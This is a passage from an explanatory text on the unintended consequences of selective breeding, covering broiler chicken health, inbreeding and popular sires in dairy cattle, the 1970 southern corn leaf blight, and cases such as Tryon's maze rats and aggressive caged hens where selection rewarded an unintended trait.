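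Riber and Wurtz say that modern broilers have proportionally smaller hearts and lungs than the 1957 strain, but the Alberta team found no significant difference in heart weight between the 1957 and 2005 strains after allowing for body size. Both findings can be true, because the heart grows more slowly than the rest of the body in all these birds. By the team's equations, the heart weighs about 0.6% as much as the carcass in a 1957 male with a 500-gram carcass, and just under 0.5% in a 2005 male with a 3-kilogram carcass. Selection has produced birds that reach a large size, with the proportions that go with it, when they are only weeks old, but it may not have shrunk the heart for a bird of a given size.

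### Defects in the breast muscle

Selection has also damaged the muscle that breeders wanted to enlarge. In wooden breast, muscle fibres die and tough connective tissue replaces them, so the fillet feels hard. White striping produces pale lines of fat and scar tissue along the fibres, and in "spaghetti meat" the fibres separate into strings. The likely cause is excessive metabolic strain in such large, fast-growing muscle. But *Comparative metabolomic analysis of spaghetti meat and wooden breast in broiler chickens* notes that researchers still have no clear explanation for wooden breast.

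The reported frequencies of breast muscle disorders vary widely, partly because some researchers count mild cases. *Nutritional Composition, Technological Quality, and Sensory Attributes of Chicken Breast Meat* cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which 64.7% of birds had white striping, 12% had spaghetti meat and 11% had wooden breast. Che and Hall (2024), in *Spaghetti meat and woody breast myopathies in broiler chickens*, left white striping out of their comparison because it now occurs in nearly all commercial breast fillets.

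In an experiment that Riber and Wurtz describe, severe white striping was more common in broilers that grew slightly faster. These birds gained 55 grams a day on a high-energy diet, while birds of the same strain gained 50 on a low-energy diet. It is unclear how much defects such as white striping and wooden breast hurt the birds. One study found that birds with wooden breast walked worse, but another found no link with slight walking problems.

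### Appetite and the parent birds

Like Roberts's fast-growing mice, broilers eat a lot, and selection for weight has changed how their appetite is controlled. Rauw and colleagues describe experiments on two lines of chickens, one selected for high weight at eight weeks and the other for low weight. Researchers damaged a part of the brain's hypothalamus that helps an animal stop eating when it has had enough. Birds from the low line became obese, as expected, but birds from the high line did not. This suggests that selection had already impaired this mechanism in the high line.

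Force-feeding gave a similar result. On their first day of life, chicks from the low line could take in far more food than they chose to eat, but chicks from the high line could take in no more than they already ate. The high-line chicks seemed to eat until their gut was full, regardless of how much food they needed.

A big appetite suits a broiler slaughtered at about six weeks, but its parents carry the same alleles and have to live long enough to reproduce. Overweight hens are less fertile, and their ovaries tend to release eggs at the wrong time or more than one at once. In the two experimental lines, 17.1% of the high line's eggs had defects such as double yolks or missing shells, compared with 2.4% of the low line's.

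Breeders restrict the feed of broilers' parents to protect their fertility and health, but Riber and Wurtz warn that this can leave the parents chronically hungry and frustrated. A breeder who looked only at broilers would miss this problem because it affects the previous generation. It is also hard to breed out, because the appetite that causes problems in the parents helps their offspring grow.

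### Why competing companies met the same problems

The industry dealt with many side effects by changing how it kept the birds. Misztal and Lourenco list some of these changes in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*. Farmers used lighting to manage the birds' appetite, added new males to breeding flocks when too many males died, and gave antibiotics when the birds became more prone to disease. When fewer eggs hatched, hatcheries changed how they heated and cooled the incubators.

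Misztal and Lourenco credit Eitan and Soller with observing that all the main breeding companies had similar problems at the same time. These side effects appeared one after another over the years, while growth kept improving for more than 60 generations without levelling off.

Eitan and Soller proposed that selection and management drive each other. A new lighting schedule or incubator makes a side effect tolerable, so companies can keep selecting for growth until the next problem appears. They also suggested that selection changes the genetic background in a regular order. Alleles that previously made little difference would then begin to matter through epistasis, supplying new variation for further selection. This second idea is more speculative than the first, which requires only ordinary genetics and commercial pressure.

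These side effects were probably not accidents of drift, because different companies' birds showed similar problems at similar times. If chance in the choice of founders had caused them, one company's birds might have had weak legs and another's poor fertility, as in the imaginary chicken lines that started with different alleles. The similarity suggests a common cause, such as the limits of a chicken's body under the same kind of selection. But it is weaker evidence than replicate lines in an experiment would provide, because competing companies may have had related stock, used the same feeds and drugs, and started looking for a defect once a rival's customers complained of it.

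If the side effects are repeatable, someone could in principle have foreseen them by watching a flock that had already been selected further for fast growth. But the companies progressed at about the same pace, so none of them had such a flock to watch. Breeders of other species could learn from broilers, and in 1998 Rauw and colleagues suggested treating the broiler's problems as an early sign of what pigs and cattle might face.

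Measuring genetic correlations in the early flocks might not have given much warning. In the study of 13 strains, lameness increased steadily with weight, but only above about 1.25 kilograms. In 1965, Dutch farmers slaughtered their broilers at an average of 1.25 kilograms, at 59 days old. By 1996 the average was 1.9 kilograms, at 44 days. If the threshold was similar in the 1965 birds, a geneticist at the time would have found little connection between weight and lameness, because many of the birds had not reached that weight. A correlation describes only the range of animals measured, and selection later made broilers heavier than the birds in that range.

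Geneticists can still predict in general that selection will cause some harm. Selection makes a favoured allele more common, along with whatever lies close to it on the chromosome, and sometimes that includes a rare, harmful recessive allele. If 1% of the copies of a gene in a flock are harmful, only one bird in 10,000 inherits two of them and shows the effect. If selection for a nearby allele raises the frequency to 20%, one bird in 25 does. The harm may therefore go unnoticed for generations before it becomes common. But geneticists can't predict from this which organ will suffer, and different companies would probably carry different rare alleles, so the simultaneous problems are easier to explain by shared physiology.

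People usually notice side effects late. Groen Kennisnet's *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024) points out that breeders need time to realise that a problem is structural rather than a coincidence, and that it is spreading through the population. Losses will take even longer to notice if better management conceals them.

Rauw and colleagues expected new DNA techniques to speed up both production gains and side effects. Many breeders have since adopted genomic selection, choosing parents by thousands of DNA markers. Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Interpretive Summary*, say that early results were good even for traits such as fertility and survival, but that unofficial reports now describe more frequent problems in several secondary traits. In pigs, genetic correlations between growth and reproduction have become more unfavourable, which fits both the resource argument and Hazel's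 older explanation that selection first uses up the alleles that improve both traits. The unofficial reports are weak evidence because they come from the industry without published counts.

### Birds selected on clean farms and raised on ordinary ones

Breeding companies keep their most valuable birds on biosecure farms with strict hygiene, because an infection could wipe out a line or spread to customers around the world. Their broiler descendants live on commercial farms with more germs and less controlled conditions. *Benefits of testing in both bio-secure and production environments in genomic selection* (Chu, Alemu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of *Mycoplasma*, bacteria that the largest breeding programmes have eliminated from their own birds but that cause chronic trouble in many commercial flocks.

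The best birds on a clean farm may not have the best offspring on an ordinary one. For instance, an allele that speeds up growth but weakens the immune system could be an advantage on a farm without disease but a handicap on other farms. This is a genotype-by-environment interaction, meaning that genetic differences have different effects in different environments. Geneticists treat weight on the two kinds of farm as two traits, as Falconer did with growth on two diets.

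The genetic correlation between broiler weight on the clean farm and on commercial farms is well below 1. Chu and colleagues cite estimates of 0.46 to 0.69 from one study and 0.74 to 0.82 from another. *Selective genotyping strategies for a sib test scheme of a broiler breeder* (2023) estimated it at 0.59, using records from the company Cobb-Vantress on the offspring of 519 roosters and 2,368 hens. If heritability and selection intensity are the same in both places, selecting on the clean farm then improves weight on commercial farms only 59% as much as selecting there directly would.

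Companies can't choose breeding birds from commercial farms, because a bird exposed to disease there can't return to the breeding farm. They can instead test the candidates' brothers and sisters on commercial farms. Chu and colleagues simulated a programme in which 16 roosters and 160 hens produced 1,280 chicks in each round of selection. Sending more chicks to commercial farms gave better information about their relatives but left fewer candidates to choose from. When the genetic correlation between performance on the two kinds of farm was 0.5 or 0.7, sending 30% of the chicks improved commercial performance fastest. When it was 0.9, the information gained from sending any chicks did not make up for the loss of candidates.

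The same gap between clean breeding farms and commercial farms can hide side effects. A weakness that appears only in infected birds or on wet litter may not show up on a clean farm. For foot dermatitis, a painful skin condition that wet litter makes worse, Chu and colleagues cite correlations of 0.78 to 0.82 between the two environments, so selecting against it on a clean farm should help commercial birds considerably. Each health trait needs its own estimate, however, because a high correlation for foot dermatitis doesn't imply a high one for heart problems.

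### Have legs and hearts improved?

Breeding companies argue that the worst of these problems are behind them because they have selected for health as well as growth for decades. They have good evidence that such selection can work. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026) describes records from commercial purebred lines in which several measures of leg health improved substantially over 25 years. The heritability of walking ability is only 0.14 to 0.24, but that is enough for steady progress in large flocks. The unfavourable genetic correlations between leg health and weight are only moderate, so breeders can find families that do well in both.

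Growth may also be levelling off. A table in *Changes in Muscle Fiber Growth and the Emergence of Muscle Myopathies* lists the 56-day weight of broilers as 4,202 grams in the early 2000s and 4,318 grams in 2018 to 2024, a rise of under 3%. Breast meat rose from 22.2% to 23.4%, so the birds may have become slightly more front-heavy. The table combines experimental data with figures from the breeding company Aviagen, so these small differences could come from the change of source.

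The companies' records describe pedigree birds on their own farms, not the billions of broilers their customers raise. In its *Scientific Opinion on the influence of genetic parameters on the welfare* (2010), the European Food Safety Authority judged that ascites had probably become less common over the previous ten years, because breeders had selected against it. But it could not work out how much any trait had improved, because the breeders' data were confidential, and it asked for independent public records for each genetic line.

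Independent evidence supports the companies most strongly on heart problems and one leg disorder. Riber and Wurtz find that the high rates of ascites come from older studies, and that selection has reduced tibial dyschondroplasia. In one recent comparison, slaughterhouses rejected only 0.16% of fast-growing birds for ascites and none from two slower-growing strains, so the disease still seems to be linked to growth even though it has become rare. These figures exclude birds that died on the farm.

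The evidence on walking is less clear. Lisiecka and colleagues list three large surveys. The first, from 2008, found abnormal walking in 27.6% of about 51,000 broilers. Later ones found moderate to severe problems in 24.6% of 5,900 birds (2017) and about 19% of 7,500 (2019). Lisiecka and colleagues advise caution in comparing the surveys, which differed in the birds' ages, strains, housing and scoring, so the falling percentages may not reflect steady progress.

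In Denmark, by contrast, two surveys found that walking had worsened. In 2016 and 2017, 36.2% of conventional broilers had a walking score of 2 or worse shortly before slaughter. By 2022, walking had deteriorated considerably in both conventional and organic flocks, and birds with a perfect score had become eight times rarer on organic farms. Between the surveys, the organic farms had switched to another strain, and the permitted growth rate had risen from 35 to 38 grams a day. The organic decline may therefore reflect the change of strain and slightly faster growth, so it cannot show whether any one strain got better or worse.

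The newest studies also disagree. In a 2026 experiment, *Slower growth, indoor environmental enrichment, or covered veranda access*, only two of 320 Ross 308 broilers had the worst score on a three-point scale at 32 days. This is encouraging, but all the birds had an enriched pen or a covered veranda, both of which promote exercise, and they weighed less than 2 kilograms. *Top-view characterization of broiler walking ability and leg health using computer vision* (2024) examined 118 broilers at 34 days, when they weighed about 2.3 kilograms. On the six-point scale, 32.2% scored 2 and 7.6% scored 3 or worse, and the birds that walked badly were heavier. *Early-life thermal stress and mid-growth light intensity as key environmental predictors*, a 2026 study of commercial flocks, cites estimates that leg disorders still account for 15% to 30% of production losses.

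Breeders may well have improved the legs of their pedigree birds even though commercial broilers still walk badly. Selection for leg health works against selection for growth and breast meat, and the result depends on the birds' weight and age at slaughter. Lisiecka and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that it is unresolved whether breeding for better legs can fully offset continued selection for growth and breast meat. Answering this would require repeated surveys of the same strains at the same weight, with the same scoring. EFSA asked for something similar in 2010.

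## Inbreeding, popular sires and uniform crops

Broilers became lame because breeders selected for growth, and selection for a different trait would probably not have harmed their legs. Breeding from only a few parents can do harm whatever trait the breeder selects, because every later generation carries copies of those parents' alleles, including the harmful ones.

### How fast inbreeding builds up

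If two half-siblings by the same bull mate, their calf may inherit copies of the same allele of the bull's from both parents. Geneticists call such copies identical by descent. The inbreeding coefficient, F, is the probability that an animal's two alleles at a locus are identical by descent. *Analysis of Ancestral Inbreeding Across Main Founders and Ancestors* credits this measure to Sewall Wright. F is 12.5% for the calf of half-siblings and 25% for the calf of full siblings, if the siblings' ancestors were unrelated.

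F also rises in a closed herd whose owner never mates close relatives, because after enough generations all the animals are related. In an idealised population of N parents that mate at random, there are 2N copies of each locus, so the two alleles in a newborn come from the same copy with probability 1/(2N). Real herds lose diversity faster than this. Geneticists therefore replace N with the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity as fast as the real one. The rise in F per generation is then

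ΔF = 1 ÷ (2Ne)

and for a herd with Nm breeding males and Nf breeding females,

Ne = 4 · Nm · Nf ÷ (Nm + Nf)

A herd with 10 bulls and 1,000 cows has an Ne of 40,000 ÷ 1,010, or about 40, so F rises by about 1.3% a generation. After ten generations, F is 1 − (1 − 0.0126)¹⁰, or about 12%. The average calf is then nearly as inbred as the calf of half-siblings.

Keeping more cows would hardly help. With 10,000 cows, Ne would still be only 40, because half of every calf's alleles come from one of the ten bulls. Adding ten bulls instead would raise it to 78. *Genomic selection strategies to overcome genotype by environment interactions* cites the Food and Agriculture Organization's standard that inbreeding should rise by less than 1% per generation. By the formula, 13 bulls would be enough to meet it.

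In practice 13 bulls might not be enough. The formula works only if each bull has the same chance of leaving offspring and the choice of parents doesn't depend on family. Selection violates both conditions. The best bull gets the most matings, and because his sons inherit his good alleles, several of the next generation's bulls are likely to be brothers.

Ne also determines the strength of genetic drift. If an allele has frequency p, chance typically moves it up or down in one generation by about

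√[p(1 − p) ÷ (2Ne)]

For an allele at 50%, that is 5.6 percentage points when Ne is 40, but only 1.1 when Ne is 1,000.

### Inbreeding depression and purging

Inbreeding depression is the loss of health, fertility or vigour that follows mating between relatives. It happens largely because harmful alleles are often recessive. Selection acts on a harmful dominant allele in every animal that carries it, but a rare recessive allele is nearly always paired with a normal one, so it does no damage.

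Let q be the frequency of a harmful recessive allele. The proportion of animals with two copies is

q² + F · q(1 − q)

If q is 1%, as in the broiler example, an F of 12% raises this proportion from one animal in 10,000 to about one in 780. If the founders of the ten-bull herd carried mildly harmful recessive alleles at 500 loci, each with a frequency of 1%, animals would at first have two harmful copies at an average of 0.05 loci per animal. After ten generations, the average would be about 0.6.

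These figures are averages over many possible herds. In any one herd, drift eliminates most rare alleles and makes a few common, so F can help a breeder forecast a general decline but not particular defects.

The size of the decline also varies. The Bullvine, a dairy trade publication, uses estimates that each additional percentage point of inbreeding reduces milk yield by 80 to 108 pounds (36 to 49 kilograms) per lactation. *Single‐Step Breeding Value Estimations and Optimum Contribution Selection* found negligible effects of inbreeding on the production traits it covered in an endangered German breed.

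Inbreeding also exposes harmful alleles to selection, which can then remove them, a process called purging. If a recessive allele has a frequency of 1% and mating is random, only 1% of its copies are in animals that carry two. If the inbreeding coefficient (F) is 12%, nearly 13% are. When carrying two copies kills the animal or makes it sterile, those copies disappear from the population.

Purging works poorly on alleles that do only slight harm. As a rough rule, drift outweighs selection if an allele reduces the number of offspring by less than 1/(2Ne), which is 1.3% in the ten-bull herd. An allele that makes cows slightly less fertile can spread there by chance, and if it completely replaces the normal allele, selection within the herd cannot bring the normal one back. Farming can weaken purging further, because a vet may save an animal that would otherwise have died, and demand for a bull's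 semen depends more on his daughters' milk than on his own vigour.

Italian Holstein cows with many long stretches of identical DNA, a sign of recent inbreeding, were less likely to stay in the herd. Short stretches, which usually date from inbreeding many generations ago, had no such effect. This pattern fits purging, because selection has had more time to remove the worst alleles from the older stretches, though short stretches are also harder to detect reliably.

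### Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief

Artificial insemination allows one bull to father thousands of calves. If many breeders choose the same bull, his harmful recessive alleles spread along with his good ones. This is called the popular sire effect. Adams et al. (2016) traced one such case to Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962 whose daughters gave a lot of milk. He had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million recorded great-granddaughters, and about 14% of the breed's genome now comes from him.

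Chief also carried one defective copy of the gene *APAF1*. A fetus that inherits two defective copies dies, usually between 60 and 200 days into the pregnancy. Chief was healthy, and so were his calves, unless the mother carried the same defect. The deaths became common only when breeders mated his descendants with one another. In the 1980s and 1990s, more than 8% of American Holsteins were carriers.

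A harmful allele can also spread because it lies next to a favoured one, which geneticists call hitchhiking. This can happen in broilers. Decades after Chief's birth, 3.2% of the Holsteins in a large DNA database still carried the complete stretch of about 7 million DNA letters around his defective gene, and 4.5% carried at least part of it. A favoured allele in that stretch could have helped the defect spread, but Chief's popularity alone would have been enough.

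Some lethal alleles spread through pleiotropy, because a single copy has a useful effect. Adams et al. cite a deletion in Nordic Red cattle that raises milk yield in carriers and kills embryos that inherit two copies. Selection for milk yield keeps such an allele common, no matter how many bulls breeders use.

Farmers had little chance of noticing Chief's defect, because cows lose pregnancies for many reasons and there were no living animals with two defective copies to examine. Geneticists eventually found the defect by looking for the absence of such animals.

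Researchers used DNA markers to follow haplotypes, which are sets of neighbouring alleles that an animal inherits together. One haplotype, HH1, made up 2.25% of the copies of its chromosome region. None of the 58,453 Holsteins tested had two copies, although about 30 would be expected under random mating and 23 given the matings that had actually taken place. If HH1 were harmless, the chance of finding none would be about one in ten billion. A larger set of more than 78,000 animals also included none with two copies.

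The HH1 region contains many genes, so researchers narrowed it down using eight living animals that had the full haplotype from one parent and a piece of it from the other. Since each animal had survived with two copies of its piece, that piece could not contain the lethal mutation. Excluding these pieces reduced the region from about 7.1 million DNA letters to 3.2 million.

Adams et al. then compared the DNA of Chief and three of his sons, two of whom carried HH1. In the remaining region, Chief had only three unusual variants in the protein-coding parts of genes, and two did not change the protein. The third put a stop signal in the middle of *APAF1*, which removes more than half of the protein. Embryos need this protein to remove surplus cells as the brain and other organs form, and most mice without the gene die before birth.

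In tests of 758 animals, all 497 presumed HH1 carriers had a single copy of the mutation. Routine testing of 246,773 more Holsteins found 5,299 carriers and no animals with two copies, although random mating would have produced about 28. An undetected mutation in the same haplotype could in theory explain their absence, but this is unlikely because the known mutation truncates the protein.

Adams et al. estimated the number of lost pregnancies from the share of parents that carry the mutation. If 4.5% of parents are carriers and each carrier passes it on half the time, the proportion of embryos with two copies is 0.0225², or about 0.05%. Among 30 million cows, that comes to about 15,000 lost pregnancies a year, or 525,000 over 35 years. At $800 each, the losses total about $420 million. Adams et al. valued the extra milk from using Chief instead of an average bull at $30 billion.

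Both totals are rough. The estimate of lost pregnancies assumes a constant carrier frequency of 4.5%; at 8%, the yearly number would be 48,000. The milk estimate leaves out the extra feed needed to produce more milk, and it compares Chief with an average bull, although breeders could have chosen another good one. Even so, the gap between the totals is so large that using Chief was almost certainly profitable. Holding down a carrier's share can still reduce losses greatly, because they are proportional to the square of the carrier frequency. By 2015, with a genetic test available, only 2% of Holsteins were carriers, a quarter of the earlier level, which implies about a sixteenth of the losses.

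The effect also appears in French farm records. *Detection of Haplotypes Associated with Prenatal Death in Dairy Cattle* reports that mating HH1 carrier bulls to daughters of carriers reduced the calving rate by 9.9% in heifers and 4.9% in older cows.

Chief's mutation is one of many. Ben Braiek, Fabre and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of homozygous haplotypes carrying putative recessive lethal mutations*, searched the DNA of 19,102 French dairy sheep and found 11 haplotypes for which far fewer animals than expected carried two copies. Between 3.7% and 12.1% of the sheep carried each one. In pigs, *Loss of function mutations in essential genes cause embryonic lethality in pigs* reports a haplotype for which the researchers expected 126 animals with two copies and found none. This method can't detect alleles that make animals only slightly weaker, because those animals survive to be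 counted.

### Dairy cattle under genomic selection

Breeders once had to wait years for a bull's daughters to give milk before they knew how good he was. With genomic selection, they can judge him from his DNA while he is still a calf, so they can breed from younger animals. Shorter generations increase inbreeding per year, even if the rate per generation (ΔF) stays the same.

The average inbreeding of American Holstein cows rose from 4.6% in 2000 to 5.6% in 2009 and 6.6% in 2015, according to VanRaden's *Genomic Tools to Improve Progress and Preserve Variation for Future Generations*. *Inbreeding*, an episode of the University of Minnesota Extension podcast The Moos Room, gives 2025 averages of 10.9% for Holstein females and 9.3% for Jerseys. The two sources may have calculated the Holstein averages differently, so the rise since 2015 is uncertain.

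The Bullvine reports that inbreeding averaged 9.99% in Canadian Holstein heifers born in 2024, and that it had risen by 0.25 percentage points a year since 2010, more than twice as fast as in Jerseys. In Italian Holsteins, inbreeding rose by 0.14 points a year before genomic selection and by 0.47 points a year afterwards.

Shorter generations don't fully explain the acceleration. *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs* compared breeding schemes with the same generation length and found that using genomic selection for females increased the rate of inbreeding by 14% to 83%. Genetic progress was also faster, but each unit of inbreeding brought less progress than when breeders chose hens by their own performance.

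If a Holstein generation lasts four years, a rise in inbreeding of 0.25 percentage points a year is about 1 point per generation, which corresponds to an effective population size (Ne) of about 50. *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis of four geographically distinct Holstein cattle* cites values from 49 to 127 for several countries, so this estimate is near the low end. At that rate, a breed with millions of cows is losing diversity about as fast as a closed herd with 13 bulls and 1,000 cows.

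Milk yields can keep rising while inbreeding depression cancels part of the gain, so a farmer will not notice the loss from milk records alone. *What Role Does Inbreeding Play in Genetic Base Changes?* (Cole, 2025) reports that a parent's genetic contribution to each daughter's milk yield rose by 752 pounds per lactation between American Holsteins born in 2015 and those born in 2020. By the estimates above, two extra percentage points of inbreeding would reduce yield by roughly 160 to 216 pounds.

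### Optimal contribution selection

Breeders can limit inbreeding by controlling how many offspring each parent leaves. In optimal contribution selection, a computer finds the share of offspring each parent should contribute to produce the best offspring without exceeding a set level of kinship. The kinship of two animals is the probability that two alleles drawn at random from the same locus, one from each animal, are identical by descent. It equals the inbreeding coefficient (F) that their offspring would have.

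If cᵢ is the share of offspring from parent i, uᵢ is that parent's breeding value and kᵢⱼ is the kinship of parents i and j, the task is to

maximise Σ cᵢuᵢ, while keeping ΣΣ cᵢcⱼkᵢⱼ below the cap

Suppose a breeder has three bulls. Bull A's breeding value is 10 units above the herd average, his full brother B's is 9 above, and the unrelated bull C's is 7 above. The kinship between A and B is 0.25, and each bull's kinship with himself is 0.5, because two random draws of a gene from one animal give the same copy half the time.

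| Share of offspring from A, B and C | Average breeding value of the bulls used | Average kinship |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 9.5 | 0.38 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| 46%, 26%, 28% | 8.9 | 0.24 |

A breeder who simply avoids using brothers would split the matings between A and C. Using all three bulls in unequal shares gives a higher average breeding value and slightly lower kinship. Finding such combinations among hundreds of candidates is hard without a computer.

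The cap still slows progress. Compared with using only A, the shares in the last row give up 11% of the bulls' superiority in that generation. The cap recovers some of this later by preserving additive genetic variance, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − F. In the ten-bull herd, ten generations of inbreeding would remove about 12% of that variance and slow the response to selection by about 6%. Over a few generations, the cap therefore probably loses more progress than it preserves. Its main short-term benefit is protection against defects like Chief's. If only one company adopts the cap, it may lose customers to its competitors.

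American dairy evaluations use a milder approach, lowering a bull's published value if he is closely related to the breed. Cole gives the example of Supersire, an older Holstein bull. In December 2024 his expected future inbreeding, a measure of his relationship to young females of the breed, was 13.5%, compared with 7.5% for the reference population, and his milk value carried a penalty of 441 pounds. In April 2025 the reference moved to cows born five years later, whose figure was 9.4%. Supersire's penalty fell to 310 pounds, although his own figure had barely changed. The penalty depends on how a bull compares with the rest of the breed, so it weakens as the whole breed becomes more inbred, whereas a fixed cap on the rise in kinship does not.

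### Texas cytoplasm maize

Standard kinship calculations cover only the DNA in the cell nucleus. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a small amount of DNA of their own, which maize plants inherit from the mother. By 1970 most American maize had the same type of mitochondria, even though its nuclear genes varied.

Seed companies had chosen this type to save labour. To produce hybrid maize, they plant two inbred lines side by side and harvest seed from one, which must not pollinate itself. Workers used to prevent self-pollination by pulling off that line's tassels, the male flowers, by hand. Plants with "Texas cytoplasm" produce no working pollen, so companies bred it into their seed-bearing lines. Cytoplasm is the part of the cell outside the nucleus, where the mitochondria are.

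A mitochondrial gene called *T-urf13* causes the sterility. According to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*, it arose when recombination joined parts of two other genes, and most of it comes from DNA that doesn't normally code for protein. Its protein, URF13, sits in the inner mitochondrial membrane. Researchers still don't know exactly how it stops pollen from developing.

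Researchers understand the side effect better. When certain substances bind to URF13, it forms pores in the mitochondrial membrane, according to *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*. The mitochondria lose the voltage they use to supply energy, and the cell dies. One such substance is a toxin from race T, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The protein that made the plants convenient for seed companies therefore also made them vulnerable to the fungus. Field trials could not reveal this vulnerability while race T was absent.

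There were some warnings. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new strain to 1961 in the Philippines and its arrival in the Corn Belt to 1969. A plant pathologist's recollection from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) describes an early test prompted by another disease, yellow leaf blight. Two researchers planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. The experiment was well controlled but came too late to change what farmers planted in 1970.

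According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, an estimated 85% to 90% of that year's crop had Texas cytoplasm. The official forecast of 4.8 billion bushels, at 83.1 bushels an acre, implies about 58 million harvested acres, so roughly 50 million acres (20 million hectares) were vulnerable. Race T spread through the southeastern states between February and June. Moist winds then carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario.

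The harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of the forecast, a loss of about 15%, though drought caused part of it. Bruns puts the cost at $1 billion in the money of the time. The damage varied widely, and some fields lost nearly their entire crop.

The fungus survived the winter, but maize yields still reached a record in 1971. Bauer considers cool, dry weather the main reason the disease did less harm, though growers had also planted more resistant seed than expected. About 55% of the Corn Belt's maize acreage still had slight or mild infections, so a warmer, wetter summer could have caused heavy losses again.

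*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology, rather than a blunder by breeders, as is usually claimed. That is fair about the toxin, since American breeders had no obvious reason to suspect that male sterility would make plants sensitive to it. The decision to put one cytoplasm in nearly the whole crop is harder to excuse. If only a quarter of the crop had carried it, race T could still have ruined many fields, but most of the country's maize would have escaped, even if nobody had known about the weakness in advance.

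## When the selection test rewards something else: rats, hens and beetles

Seed companies that wanted maize without working pollen got it, but other breeders have improved a measured trait for generations and then found that it wasn't the quality they wanted. This can happen whenever an animal can score well in more than one way, because selection favours any heritable difference that raises the score.

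### Tryon's maze

Robert Tryon, a psychologist at the University of California, bred rats to find out how much heredity contributes to differences in learning. He ran 142 unselected rats 19 times each through a maze with 17 blind alleys and food at the end (Tryon 1942, *Individual Differences*). A rat's score was the number of times it entered a blind alley. He mated the rats that made the fewest of these errors with one another, did the same with those that made the most, and repeated this in later generations. The first offspring of the two groups differed little, but *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a history of the work, reports that the lines had almost completely separated after seven generations. Psychologists came to call the lines "maze-bright" and "maze-dull".

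Rats' scores in this maze were very consistent. Tryon estimated their reliability at 0.99, where 1 would mean that chance played no part. When rats relearned the maze six to eight months later, their new scores correlated at about 0.8 with their old ones. The errors therefore reflected lasting differences between rats, but the reliability figure doesn't show what those differences were. A rat might make few errors because it learns quickly, because it badly wants the food, or because the apparatus doesn't frighten it.

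Tryon knew about this problem and advised psychologists to define a behaviour by the exact measurement, such as errors in a particular maze over a set number of trials. He advised against the phrase "maze ability" because it implies a general capacity to learn mazes. He also noted that correlations between rats' results on different learning tasks ranged from zero to nearly 1. In other experiments, he switched off the lights after rats had learned the maze. Their ranking hardly changed, so by then good performance did not depend on good eyesight.

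In 1949 Lloyd Searle gave bright and dull rats a wider set of tests, including other mazes, an escape from water and measures of fear. The bright rats did not do better on every test. They were keener on food than the dull rats, less eager to escape from water, more timid in open spaces and less afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Searle found no evidence that the lines differed in their general capacity to learn. Tryon's maze was automated and had food at the end, so he may have selected partly for appetite and calmness around machinery.

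The bright rats showed no general advantage in other tests either. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews a 1946 experiment in which Edward Tolman and his colleagues taught 56 rats from both lines an indirect route to food. They then blocked the route and opened a fan of new paths, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. About as many dull rats as bright ones took this shortcut. Duvelle and Grieves point out that rats could solve Tryon's maze by memorising a series of left and right turns, or perhaps by following the scent of earlier rats. Neither method requires the sense of direction needed to take a shortcut.

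The dull line even did better at some tasks. In *Performance of "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats on an automated visual discrimination task*, Markowitz and Sorrells (1969) tested 25 descendants of the two lines. To avoid an electric shock, a rat had to enter whichever of two compartments was lit. After ten correct choices in a row, the dark compartment became the correct one, and the rule switched twice more. The dull rats needed an average of 92.7 trials to learn each rule and made 37 errors, while the bright rats needed 119.3 trials and made 51 errors.

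The dull rats might have responded better to shocks, so Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, repeated the test with food as the reward. The dull rats did better again, and by a wider margin, although the two procedures also differed in other ways. When rats only had to learn to go left or right, the lines did equally well. Markowitz and Becker concluded that researchers should stop using "bright" and "dull" as general descriptions of these rats.

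These results show that the bright line was not brighter in general, but they don't fully explain its low error count. The rats of 1969 came from a colony that the university had kept for over 20 years, so they may have differed from Tryon's. He also had only one line in each direction, so some of the differences between the lines, as with Belyaev's foxes, may have arisen through drift and be unrelated to the maze. Researchers could test whether appetite lowered the error count by crossing the lines and checking whether the hungrier grandchildren make fewer errors.

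Another possible explanation is that the experimenters influenced the rats. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that some ordinary rats were maze-bright and others maze-dull, and the supposedly bright rats did slightly better. But *Tryon's Rat Experiment* argues that this can't explain Tryon's result, because his maze recorded errors automatically and the difference between his lines was far larger. Selection did change the rats, but more narrowly than the labels "bright" and "dull" imply.

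### Hens that harm their cage-mates

Tryon's rats took the test alone, but a caged hen's egg count depends partly on her companions. Hens peck one another, sometimes fatally, and can keep one another away from the feed. Suppose a breeder keeps four hens to a cage, and a gentle hen among other gentle hens lays 300 eggs a year. A bully gets more of the feed and lays 20 more eggs, but she makes each of her cage-mates lay 10 fewer.

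| Bullies in the cage | Eggs per bully | Eggs per gentle hen | Cage average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 320 | 290 | 297.5 |
| 2 | 310 | 280 | 295 |
| 3 | 300 | 270 | 292.5 |
| 4 | 290 | – | 290 |

In every mixed cage, a bully lays 30 more eggs than a gentle hen. A breeder who keeps the best layers will keep the bullies, and if bullying is heritable, eventually every hen will be a bully. Each hen then lays 290 eggs, fewer than if there were no bullies, even though the breeder always chose the most productive hens.

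Geneticists call the effect of one individual's genes on another's traits an indirect genetic effect. A bullying hen's direct effect on her own egg number is +20, and her indirect effect on each of three companions is −10. Her total effect on the flock is 20 − 30 = −10, but her own record includes only her direct effect and her companions' effects on her.

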